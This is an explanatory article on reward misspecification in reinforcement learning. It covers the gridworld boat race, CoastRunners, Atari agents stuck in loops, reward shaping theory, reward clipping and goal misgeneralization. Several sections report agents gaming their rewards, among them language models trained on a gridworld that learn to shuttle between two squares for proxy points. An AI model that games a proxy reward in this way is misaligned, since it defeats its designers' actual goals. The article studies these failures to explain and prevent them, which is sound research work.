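# Reward misspecification in high-dimensional reinforcement learning

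## Rewards, observations and the ways a reward can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment. A second program, the reward function, scores what happens, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total score. Reward misspecification occurs when the reward function rewards something other than what its designer wanted, and the highest-scoring behaviour is no longer the wanted one.

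Faults in the reward occur even in tiny systems. They take a particular form when the agent works from images, screens or long documents, because its input then consists of thousands or millions of numbers, while a person still has to define success in a few lines of code.

### A boat race on eight squares

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of toy environments small enough to check by hand. One is a boat race. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives its layout as a five-by-five grid with walls along the border and in the centre, which leaves a ring of eight open squares. Four of these have arrows that point clockwise. The boat starts in a corner of the ring and moves one square at a time. It loses 1 point for each move and gains 3 for entering an arrow square in the arrow's direction. The designer wants the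 boat to keep going round the track.

The program that steers the boat is the agent. The state is the full situation of the environment at one moment, which in this game is the square the boat occupies. An observation is the information the agent receives about the state, which may be incomplete. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a maze where the agent may see only what lies in front of it, and the same view of a door may belong to many different places. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is what training changes. The reward is the number the agent receives after each move, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one whole attempt. Many algorithms discount that sum so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

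Arrow squares and plain squares alternate, so a boat that circles clockwise from its corner gets +2 (3 for the arrow, minus 1 for the move), then −1, and repeats this pattern until it completes the lap after eight moves with 4 points. A boat that moves back and forth between its corner and the nearest arrow square gets the same reward at every step, so the lap won't have a higher return under any discount factor or episode length.

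Leike and colleagues give each environment a second score, which the agent never sees. In the boat race, it counts clockwise moves and subtracts counter-clockwise ones, so eight moves of lapping earn 8 and eight moves of shuttling back and forth earn 0. This hidden score stands in for the true reward, which scores what the designer wants. The arrow points are the proxy reward, which the agent trains on. The proxy is misspecified if it differs from the true reward in a way that changes which behaviour scores best. Doubling every number in the proxy would not count, because the same policies would still score best. In the boat race, only lapping scores best under the true reward, but lapping and shuttling tie for best under the proxy.

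In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. When an agent learns this in training, the behaviour is usually called reward hacking. It arises readily in the boat race. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that a network given the board as 175 numbers and trained only on the arrow points finds the shuttle by itself.

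In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models the board as text, without describing the goal or training them on the game. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, while GPT-5-mini ended up shuttling between two squares, from step 36 onwards in the episode they show. The test allowed 50 moves, which can earn at most 25 points of visible score. Qwen3 averaged 24.07 and GPT-5-mini 9.43. Because GPT-5-mini also scored poorly on the proxy, it is not a clear example of an agent exploiting the proxy to score well.

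### Four quantities that "high-dimensional" can blur

"High-dimensional" properly describes the observation space, the set of all inputs the agent can receive. Its dimension is how many numbers make up one input. People easily confuse this with how much the reward code reads, how much the designer cares about, or how many policies the agent can search, any of which might also be large.

In the boat race, the observation has 175 numbers, each 0 or 1, one for each pairing of the 25 squares with the 7 kinds of square. Only eight different boards ever occur, one for each place the boat can be. The reward inputs, meaning the quantities that the reward code reads, are the square the boat enters and the side it comes from. The designer values one attribute, progress round the track. A policy here is a fixed rule that picks one of four moves in each of eight squares, so there are 4^8 = 65,536 policies.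 Replacing the 175 numbers with a single number from 1 to 8 changes neither the set of policies nor their returns, so shuttling still earns as much reward as lapping. A learner might, however, find a given policy sooner in one format than in the other.

Atari games are the standard larger case. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presents software that turns games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into reinforcement learning tasks. The screen is 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, the joystick allows 18 actions, and the console has 128 bytes of working memory. DQN, a neural network that learned several of these games from the screen image, takes a reduced version of that image as input. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes turning each frame grey, shrinking and cropping it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacking the last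 four frames, which makes 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Whether that is a lot depends on what it is compared with. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the raw Atari screen "high-dimensional" and adds in a footnote that this means high for machine learning.

Most of those numbers are redundant, because 128 bytes of memory and some fixed game code determine the whole picture. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), the memory contents and the joystick input are enough to work out the console's next state.

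The reward code reads even less. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) notes that the reward at each step is typically the change in score since the previous frame, and that somebody has to find where each game stores its score in memory. A sample file in the Farama Foundation's *Game Integration*, the manual for a current tool of the same kind, lists a single variable, a four-byte score.

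Designers value different things. One who only wants to compare learning algorithms can treat the score as the whole aim, and Krakovna and colleagues grant that exploiting a loophole is then a sign of ability. One who wants the agent to play as a person would cares whether it reaches the end, and whether it plays at all. Bellemare and colleagues found that a policy of doing nothing beat their learning agents in Tennis, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points. Machado and colleagues describe games in which an agent can keep collecting small rewards in a loop and ignore what people take to be the main goal.

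One second of play at 60 frames per second allows 18^60, or about 10^75, sequences of actions, so no agent searches every possible policy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses "optimization power" for the range of policies that an agent can effectively search. This range depends partly on what the agent observes, but also on the size of the model, the length of training and the actions available.

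### Why the reward code reads so little

A designer could write out the right reward for the boat race by hand. Eight squares and four moves make a table of 32 entries, with +1 for each clockwise move, −1 for each counter-clockwise move and 0 for bumping into a wall.

Nobody can list a reward for every possible image. Even if every pixel were black or white, DQN would have 2^28,224 possible inputs, a number about 8,500 digits long. Most of them would never appear on a screen, but a table limited to situations that can occur would still be too large, since the console's 1,024 bits of memory have about 10^308 possible contents. So the designer writes a rule based on things that code can pick out, such as a score or a count of lives.

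The Farama Foundation manual gives one point for beating the game as the ideal reward, since an agent can earn it only by beating the game. The manual describes this reward as impractical, however, because existing algorithms make no progress towards something so hard to get. It recommends using the game's score where there is one, but warns that in some games a player can keep earning points by standing in one place and hitting the same enemy every time it reappears.

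The same problem arises outside games. Pan and colleagues give the example of a recommender system whose engineers want to serve users' well-being but find it hard to measure, so they use clicks or watch time instead. The true reward is seldom available as code. Leike and colleagues could write theirs because they had built the environments, but they point out that in real applications it exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for.

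### Misweighting, ontological and scope errors

Pan and colleagues ran the first controlled experiments on how an agent's capability affects reward hacking. They classify wrong rewards by how the proxy differs from the true reward. In their running traffic example, a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, because acceleration adds to carbon emissions.

- A misweighting error gives the right concerns the wrong weights: the reward counts both commute time and acceleration, but charges too little for acceleration.
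- An ontological error measures a concern by the wrong quantity: the reward uses the average speed of the cars where the city cares how long people take to get home.
- A scope error measures a concern over too small a region: the reward tracks speed on the highways only, and the congestion moves to local streets.

The boat race is an ontological error because the reward uses arrow squares entered as a stand-in for distance travelled. The line between error types is not always clear. In a simulated epidemic, Pan and colleagues leave political cost out of the proxy and label this ontological, though it could as easily be called a misweighting, with political cost given a weight of zero. The labels are still useful because different errors need different fixes. A new coefficient will fix a misweighted reward, but it will not help when the designer has failed to notice that two quantities that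 usually move together are not the same thing.

None of these definitions involves the observation. A reward that penalizes acceleration too little has the same flaw whether the agent receives eight numbers or 28,224.

### When the reward is right and the agent still goes wrong

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that the agent sees as pixels. The agents received a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin, which matched what the designers wanted. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

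That reward function is correct, and the fault lies in what the agent learned in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this failure as one where the model, in a new setting, still has the skills that the intended goal requires but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. An agent that merely dies or gets stuck has a different problem, a lack of capability.

The reward an agent collects is a practical way to tell bad generalisation from misspecification. A boat that shuttles without error earns as much as any boat can, whereas the CoinRun agent in the altered levels earns little under the same function that trained it. The two faults also need different remedies. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did far better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, but more varied race tracks would not help the boat as long as stepping on and off an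 arrow earns as much reward as a lap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in one system, when an imperfectly specified goal also generalises badly in use.

Rich observations contribute to bad generalisation in a fairly plain way. If a coin, a wall and the end of the level are all on screen and predict the reward equally well in training, the reward does not determine which one the agent learns to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. It is much harder to see how observation size contributes to misspecification.

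### Does the size of the observation matter by itself?

Agents with large observations usually also have bigger networks, longer training and more complicated tasks, and any of these could be the real cause of a failure. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a worse one would miss, and that designers are more likely to build in wrong assumptions when a task is too complex to consider in every detail. Neither argument depends on the observation being large. Pan and colleagues do give the observation its own role, arguing that an agent with better sensors should make better-informed decisions. But a larger observation doesn't always contain more information, since the 175 numbers in the boat race contain no more than a single number would.

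To separate these causes, an experimenter has to change the observation and keep everything else the same. This is easy to do with Atari games. The Farama Foundation's current documentation for Breakout, a game of bat, ball and bricks, offers a colour image of 100,800 numbers, a grey one of 33,600, or the 128 bytes of memory, all under the same scoring rules. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (Sygnowski and Michalewski, 2016) came close to the right experiment. It trained DQN-style networks on the memory alone and compared them with one that used the screen. In Breakout, the screen network's best score was 213, against 178 for the better of two memory networks. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the memory network led by 2,680 to 1,808. The runs were noisy and the network designs also differed, but an observation some 220 times smaller was clearly no great handicap. However, the paper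 measured the score, which is the proxy, so its results do not show whether either kind of agent was quicker to exploit it. It therefore remains unclear whether a larger observation space itself causes gaming, or whether the things that usually grow with it do.

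## Before 2013: rewards over a few chosen variables

Rewards already failed in the 1990s, when researchers usually gave an agent only a handful of numbers, chosen because they thought the task depended on them. Large observations therefore cannot be the only reason rewards fail.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then steer it to a goal a kilometre away. The agent used a few quantities, such as the angle of the handlebars and the lean of the frame. It would have learned almost nothing from a reward for arriving, because an untrained agent falls over long before it covers a kilometre. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate progress to speed up learning.

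One version of the bonus rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so the bicycle went round in small circles. According to the retelling in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), the agent could collect unlimited reward this way without ever reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to its goal.

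In the other well-known case, designers rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate. Forbes and colleagues trace the story to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). The version in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* has two states, touching and not touching, and the agent alternates between them, much as the boat does between its two squares.

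*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes simulated soccer players from the same period that also earned credit for getting near the ball and kicking it, but it does not report the incident. Andre and Teller used genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombining the better ones. They ranked six measures of success, from approaching the ball up to winning the match, and scaled them so that each outweighed all the lesser ones together. Kicking could change a team's score by at most about a hundredth of a point, while a win and a loss differed by 30 points. Once a team could score goals, the small credits stopped mattering. The team finished mid-table at the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. The caps on the small credits did more to prevent exploitation than the use of evolution did, since simulated creatures have exploited fitness functions too. Without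 a cap, a robot that earns a fresh bonus for every touch can pile up touches until they outweigh a goal.

In both failures the reward code could read the relevant variables exactly. The trouble lay in how the bonuses added up over time.

### Bonuses that cancel

Ng and colleagues asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer starts with a potential, written Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

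F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state of higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back costs one.

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) between the second and third brackets, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N moves only the two ends remain:

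γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent runs forever, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The argument also works from the middle of an episode. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The bonus changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on a, whichever action was best in s is still best.

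To compare the two bonuses, suppose the bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal and rides in a small circle, passing through points 90, 80 and 90 metres from the goal before returning to its start. Each leg takes one time step, and γ is 0.99. The first bonus gives 1 point for every 10 metres the bicycle moves toward the goal and nothing when it moves away. The second uses a potential equal to the number of metres gained since the start, divided by 10, so the four points have potentials 0, 1, 2 and 1.

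| Leg | Bonus for approach only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m to 90 m | 1 | 0.99 |
| 90 m to 80 m | 1 | 0.98 |
| 80 m to 90 m | 0 | −1.01 |
| 90 m to 100 m | 0 | −1.00 |
| Discounted total for the circuit | 1.99 | 0 |

Under the first bonus, a bicycle that circles forever collects about 50.5 points after discounting. Riding straight to the goal takes ten steps and earns bonuses worth about 9.6 points, plus the reward for reaching the goal. Circling is the better policy unless that reward is more than about 45 points. Under the potential-based bonus, each circuit adds zero points.

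Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other kinds of bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, but this is not guaranteed in general. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to such bonuses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

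Designers have continued to use unprotected bonuses and fix them by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects solutions from a contest to make a simulated person walk with an artificial leg. One team's agents learned to stand still because the original reward penalized this so little. When the team tried positive bonuses, the agents learned to collect what the team called "fake rewards", and the team switched to penalties only.

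### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus will not change which policies are optimal under the base reward, the reward the designer had before adding the bonus. If the base reward is wrong, the bonus does not correct it, and a well-chosen potential might just help the agent find the wrong policy sooner. In the boat race, shuttling would still earn exactly as much as lapping if any potential-based bonus were added to the arrow points.

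Base rewards can go wrong even when they consist of only three numbers. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) used a small textbook grid with a goal, a patch of lava and ordinary squares. They drew 1,000 reward functions at random, keeping the natural order, with lava lowest and the goal highest. In 90.5 per cent of cases, some other policy was better than the resulting one in at least one respect and worse in none. The comparison covered how likely and how quickly each policy was to reach the goal or hit the lava.

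One of their examples gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary square and 0 for the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9. Wandering forever then gives a total discounted reward of −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9, while stepping into the lava gives −1 and ends the episode. The agent therefore has little reason to avoid the lava, so a designer who uses only penalties can run into this problem too. Zhou and colleagues prove that designers can prevent it by making endless wandering worth more than reaching an obstacle and less than reaching the goal. This rule covers tasks where reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the episode, and someone must still specify which states are goals and which are obstacles.

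The designer still has to find a useful potential. Ng and colleagues suggested the optimal value function, V\*(s), which is the expected return from state s under the best policy. With this potential, the expected shaped reward is 0 for the best action in any state and negative for every worse action. The agent then needs to look only one move ahead, but the designer would have to solve the task first to know V\*.

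Cruder potentials, such as distance to the goal, are easy to write when position is one of the inputs, but they can still mislead the agent. Robohub's *reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents* describes a robot that has to slide a ring onto a peg. When the reward penalised the distance between the ring's centre and the bottom of the peg, the robot smashed the ring against the peg. The ring has to rise over the top before it can come down, so some of the right moves increase the distance. Using the same distance as a potential would not change which policy is best, but it would still steer an untrained agent towards the side of the peg.

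When the input is an image, a designer can't compute the distance between the ring and the peg without first extracting their positions from the pixels. A potential over DQN's input would have to take 28,224 numbers and return a higher value for more promising situations. A value function does this, and many reinforcement learning algorithms try to learn one during training.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* covers learners that store a separate estimate for each state and action. It shows that a learner that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potential as its initial estimates. In that setting, the bonus amounts to a first guess about which states are good. Experience will correct a bad guess, but learning will be slower.

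### Later extensions and a correction

The original proof covered tasks that never end and tasks that end in one particular final state. Many training runs instead stop after a set time or in various states, and then the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) causes trouble because the agent can influence where it finishes. If a fall ends the episode, the bicycle that falls after two legs of the circle keeps a bonus of 0.99² × 2 = 1.96 points for having fallen closer to the goal. Forbes and colleagues describe the fix that Grześ published in 2017, which sets the potential to zero at the last step, so the agent loses its accumulated bonus wherever it finishes.

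Other researchers widened the class of safe bonuses. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may change over time. In 2016, Eck and colleagues extended the result to agents that see only part of the state, by defining the potential over the agent's beliefs about the state. Wiewiora and two colleagues let the potential depend on the action as well. The subtracted term then differs between actions, so the agent has to add it back when choosing an action.

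In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed an extension that turns any bonus that depends on a state, an action and the next state into a potential-based one, so that designers would not have to find a potential themselves. In 2022 Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, proved that the extension was wrong because it preserves the best choice only for the first action of an episode. Later actions may be worse than the best available. Their replacement preserves the best policy by fading the bonus to zero during training.

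Forbes and colleagues studied curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a screen showing random images, since these never become predictable. The 1999 theorem doesn't cover curiosity bonuses because they change as the agent learns and depend on its whole history. Forbes and colleagues prove that adding a converted form of the bonus leaves the best policies unchanged, provided the bonus doesn't depend on what the agent will do later. In two small grid tasks, their method kept agents from settling on a worse policy. All of these results take the base reward as given.

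### Trade-offs that are easier to demonstrate

For some tasks the base reward is hard to specify, and driving is the usual example. A driver cares about speed, distance to other cars, staying in lane and passengers' comfort, but can't say how much of one to trade for another. Zhou and colleagues ask, for a much simpler task, whether an agent should accept an 8 per cent higher chance of hitting an obstacle for a 5 per cent higher chance of reaching the goal. Any reward function for the task implies an answer, even though few people have one ready.

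*Rewards*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for a driving simulator, says that choosing a reward that yields realistic driving is a challenging problem and leaves it unsolved. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied sanity checks to published driving rewards and found flaws in nearly all of them.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed letting an expert demonstrate the trade-offs. Their method assumes that the expert is maximising a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. A policy's return is then the weighted sum of the discounted total of each feature it accumulates over time. Two policies with the same totals have the same return whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the expert's totals performs as well as the expert, even without learning the weights.

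The algorithm works in rounds, which Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains in terms of a classifier. In each round, the classifier searches for a weighting of the features that separates the expert from every policy the learner has tried so far. The learner then trains to score well under that weighting, which makes the classifier's task harder in the next round. Abbeel and Ng show that the algorithm ends after a small number of rounds with performance close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward.

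Learning the weights from an expert avoids misweighting errors, since nobody has to choose them. Ontological and scope errors remain possible because a person still picks the features. A learner can match the expert on every listed feature and still do badly on one left off the list. With camera images, listing the features is much of the work. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that even inserting a peg using pixel input needs a non-trivial reward function. Researchers have since trained networks to fit rewards to human demonstrations and judgements.

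### When a limited agent needs a different reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that training an agent on the designer's exact objective can be a poor choice, even when someone can write that objective down. They separated the designer's objective, which they called fitness, from the reward the agent learns from. They defined the optimal reward as the one that leads a given agent to the highest average fitness over a given range of environments, so the optimal reward depends on the agent.

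In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues put a simple learner in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each time step the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let each agent live for 75,000 steps.

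Many of these rewards produced more fitness than any reward based only on eating. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst by 0.04. All the rewards that beat the best eating-only reward penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the agents stayed well watered but ate too seldom. As with the soccer robot's touches, a bonus for something useful was large enough to replace the goal.

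In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the boxes held no food for the first half of its life. The best of some 54,000 reward functions still rewarded the agent for opening boxes, so it had already learned how to get food by the time any appeared.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether the need for a separate reward comes from the agent's limits. Their agent hunted worms in three short corridors and planned a fixed number of moves ahead. The designer's objective gave a reward of 1 per worm. The alternative rewards could also reward actions that the agent had not taken recently in the same place, which encourages systematic searching. At intermediate planning depths these alternatives helped greatly, in some cases as much as at least two extra moves of lookahead. At a depth of 8 or more, enough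 to see a worm from anywhere, no reward could improve on the designer's objective.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally, so that separate rewards become less useful as agents become less limited. A bonus that compensates for a weak planner could then hurt a strong one. Their experiment does not test that, because they searched for the best reward separately at each depth and never gave a deep planner the reward that suited a shallow one.

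To test the effect of the observation, they made a second version of the task that hid the worm until the agent was on the same square, but kept the corridors and the designer's objective the same. The agent planned with practically no limit on depth, which had been enough for the best possible result when it could see the worm. Trained on the designer's objective, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, against 0.0060 for random moves. With the best alternative reward, which put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, it ate 0.0745. An ideal agent that remembered where it had looked would have eaten 0.1153. So what an agent observes can change which reward it should train on, and here the agent needed a reward further from the designer's objective when it could observe less.

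In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe the two roles of a reward as evaluating behaviour and guiding it. If a separate reward is used for guidance, somebody has to find it. Singh and colleagues simulated every candidate, which was feasible with four values to set. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out that such a search does not scale, and describes methods that adjust the reward gradually instead. These methods still work only if the designer's objective is a number they can compute.

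## 2013 to 2016: agents that learn from pixels, and a list of reward problems

Before 2013, agents that worked from images or sound mostly relied on hand-designed features. For Atari games, designers would subtract the background and give each of the 128 colours its own channel. Many games use a single colour for each kind of object, so these channels came close to marking where the objects were. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* left that step out. Its network, DQN, received 28,224 greyscale pixel values and had to learn to find the objects from them.

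For each joystick action a in a situation s, DQN estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect afterwards. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training then moves the estimate towards a target,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next situation. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and learning from them in order is inefficient and sometimes unstable. DQN therefore stored the last million frames and trained on random samples from them.

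A single network design, with the same settings throughout, learned to play seven games. Its average scores beat earlier learning methods on all seven and an expert human player on three, including Breakout, where it scored 168 to the human's 31. In Seaquest it scored 1,705, far below the human's 28,010. A larger study followed in *Nature* in 2015.

The agent's input had grown from the bicycle's handful of angles and speeds to tens of thousands of numbers, but the reward was still one number per step, the change in the game's score. DeepMind, the company that built DQN, used the score that the games' makers had written decades earlier to entertain people.

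### Clipping changes the objective

A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Larger rewards cause larger corrections to the network, so a learning rate that suits one game can fail in another. During training, the 2013 system set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. The 2015 version clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect because Atari scores are whole numbers. The 2013 paper warned that this could hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

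van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, put a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man at 25 points. Suppose the agent has time either to eat four pellets or to catch one valuable ghost.

| Option | Points in the game | Reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Eat four pellets | 100 | 4 |
| Catch one ghost | 1,600 | 1 |

In the game, the ghost is worth sixteen times as much as the four pellets together, but in training it is worth a quarter as much. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number would have been harmless, but clipping in effect multiplies each pellet's reward by 1/25 and the ghost's by 1/1,600. Pan and colleagues call this kind of error misweighting.

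van Hasselt and colleagues tested what happens without clipping. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps the real rewards and rescales the targets instead. It tracks the average and spread of the targets, trains the network on a normalised version, and adjusts the last layer so that a change of scale does not disturb existing predictions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts over pellets. The Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. Both agents saw the same screen and had the same actions.

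Across 57 games, however, clipping did surprisingly little harm. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of them, and its median improvement was only 0.4 per cent. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that clipping works well because many Atari games happen to favour collecting many rewards, whatever their size. There is no reason to expect the same of other tasks.

In Time Pilot, an aerial shooting game, the clipped agent scored higher than the Pop-Art agent. The Pop-Art agent went straight for the mothership, which earned many points quickly and moved the game to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. van Hasselt and colleagues attributed this partly to discounting. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so at about 15 decisions a second, a point earned 12 seconds later counts for only 0.16 of a point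 earned now. Even the Pop-Art agent, whose rewards were not clipped, was therefore not maximising the final score. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats clipping and discounting as two ways designers replace the objective they will later measure with one that is easier to learn.

Some later Atari agents trained on unclipped rewards. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the dominant method was to squash the agent's value estimates and leave the rewards unchanged. Designers could fix this particular error without changing the agent's observations.

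### Atari agents stuck in loops

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, compared agents with human world records. They trained two agents based on DQN and removed the usual time limits, since people had set many of the records over several hours. The better agent's median score was 3.1 per cent, where 0 is random play and 100 is the record.

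Toromanoff and colleagues found several reasons for the poor results. One was reward clipping. In Bowling, a perfect run of strikes ends in a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down separately. Another was that some agents quickly settled into a loop that gave a small, steady reward and stayed in it for the rest of training. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect the same bonus over and over until the game timed out. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

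These loops are not clear cases of reward hacking, because an agent that exploits the score should score well, and the Bank Heist agent did not. Its loop may have been close to optimal for the clipped and discounted reward that it actually received, or the agent may have stopped exploring too soon. Both explanations may also apply to Kangaroo, where the agent never tried to leave the first level. Reaching the next level may earn more points, but clipping removes differences in the size of rewards.

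Evolved players exploited design flaws in several Atari games before deep networks did. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions these earlier players, which were helped by an emulator that replayed exactly the same sequence of events each time.

### CoastRunners

In the best-known case from this period, an agent could earn reward by going in a loop. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

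The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

So the agent was good at the task that the reward defined. More training would not have sent it back to the course, because the course was worth fewer points. That makes CoastRunners a much clearer case of misspecification than Bank Heist. But it is a single anecdote, from a post that gives no count of training runs and compares the agent with people, not with other agents that had better or worse sensors.

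Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind interpret the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This fits the mechanism, because the boat earns reward again each time it circles back to a target that has reappeared, and it loses no reward for turning back. The bicycle's bonus for approaching its goal had the same flaw. But shaping normally supplements a base reward, and here there was no base reward for finishing the race. OpenAI rewarded hitting targets instead of making progress in the race, which is an ontological error in Pan and colleagues' classification. The eight-square boat race that Leike and colleagues built the following year has the same fault, so the error doesn't depend on complex visual input.

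Çağatan and Zhao trained four language models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the arrow points of the gridworld race, and all four also learned to shuttle. The two largest reached a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, compared with about 50 for steady lapping. Before training, they had scored near the minimum on both measures. Shuttling and lapping earn equal arrow points, so the result depended on which one the models tried first. They found the shuttle immediately, training reinforced it, and they never sampled a full lap.

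OpenAI proposed three directions for avoiding such rewards. An agent could learn from demonstrations, since almost everyone would try to finish the race. People could also judge whole episodes or share control with the agent, and OpenAI guessed that a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough here. Finally, an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, since racing games usually reward finishing.

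The post points out weaknesses in the last idea. An agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road is never serious. A neural network used to infer rewards might also assign high reward to situations that correspond to no sensible goal.

### Negative side effects

Six months before the CoastRunners post, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five research problems about accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. By accidents they meant harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They sorted the problems by where the design went wrong. In two, negative side effects and reward hacking, the designer has written down the wrong objective. In a third, the objective is right but impractical to check often. In the other two, the objective is right and the problem is risky exploration or conditions unlike those in training.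 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five with real-world cases to look for aspects that the technical framework omits.

A side effect arises when the objective covers one task and leaves out the rest of the world. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for moving a box across a room, with a discount factor of 0.99, and a vase stands in the way. The direct route knocks over the vase and takes eight steps, while the route around it takes ten. The discounted return is then 9.23 for the direct route and 9.04 for the longer one. This small difference is enough to favor knocking over the vase, because the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

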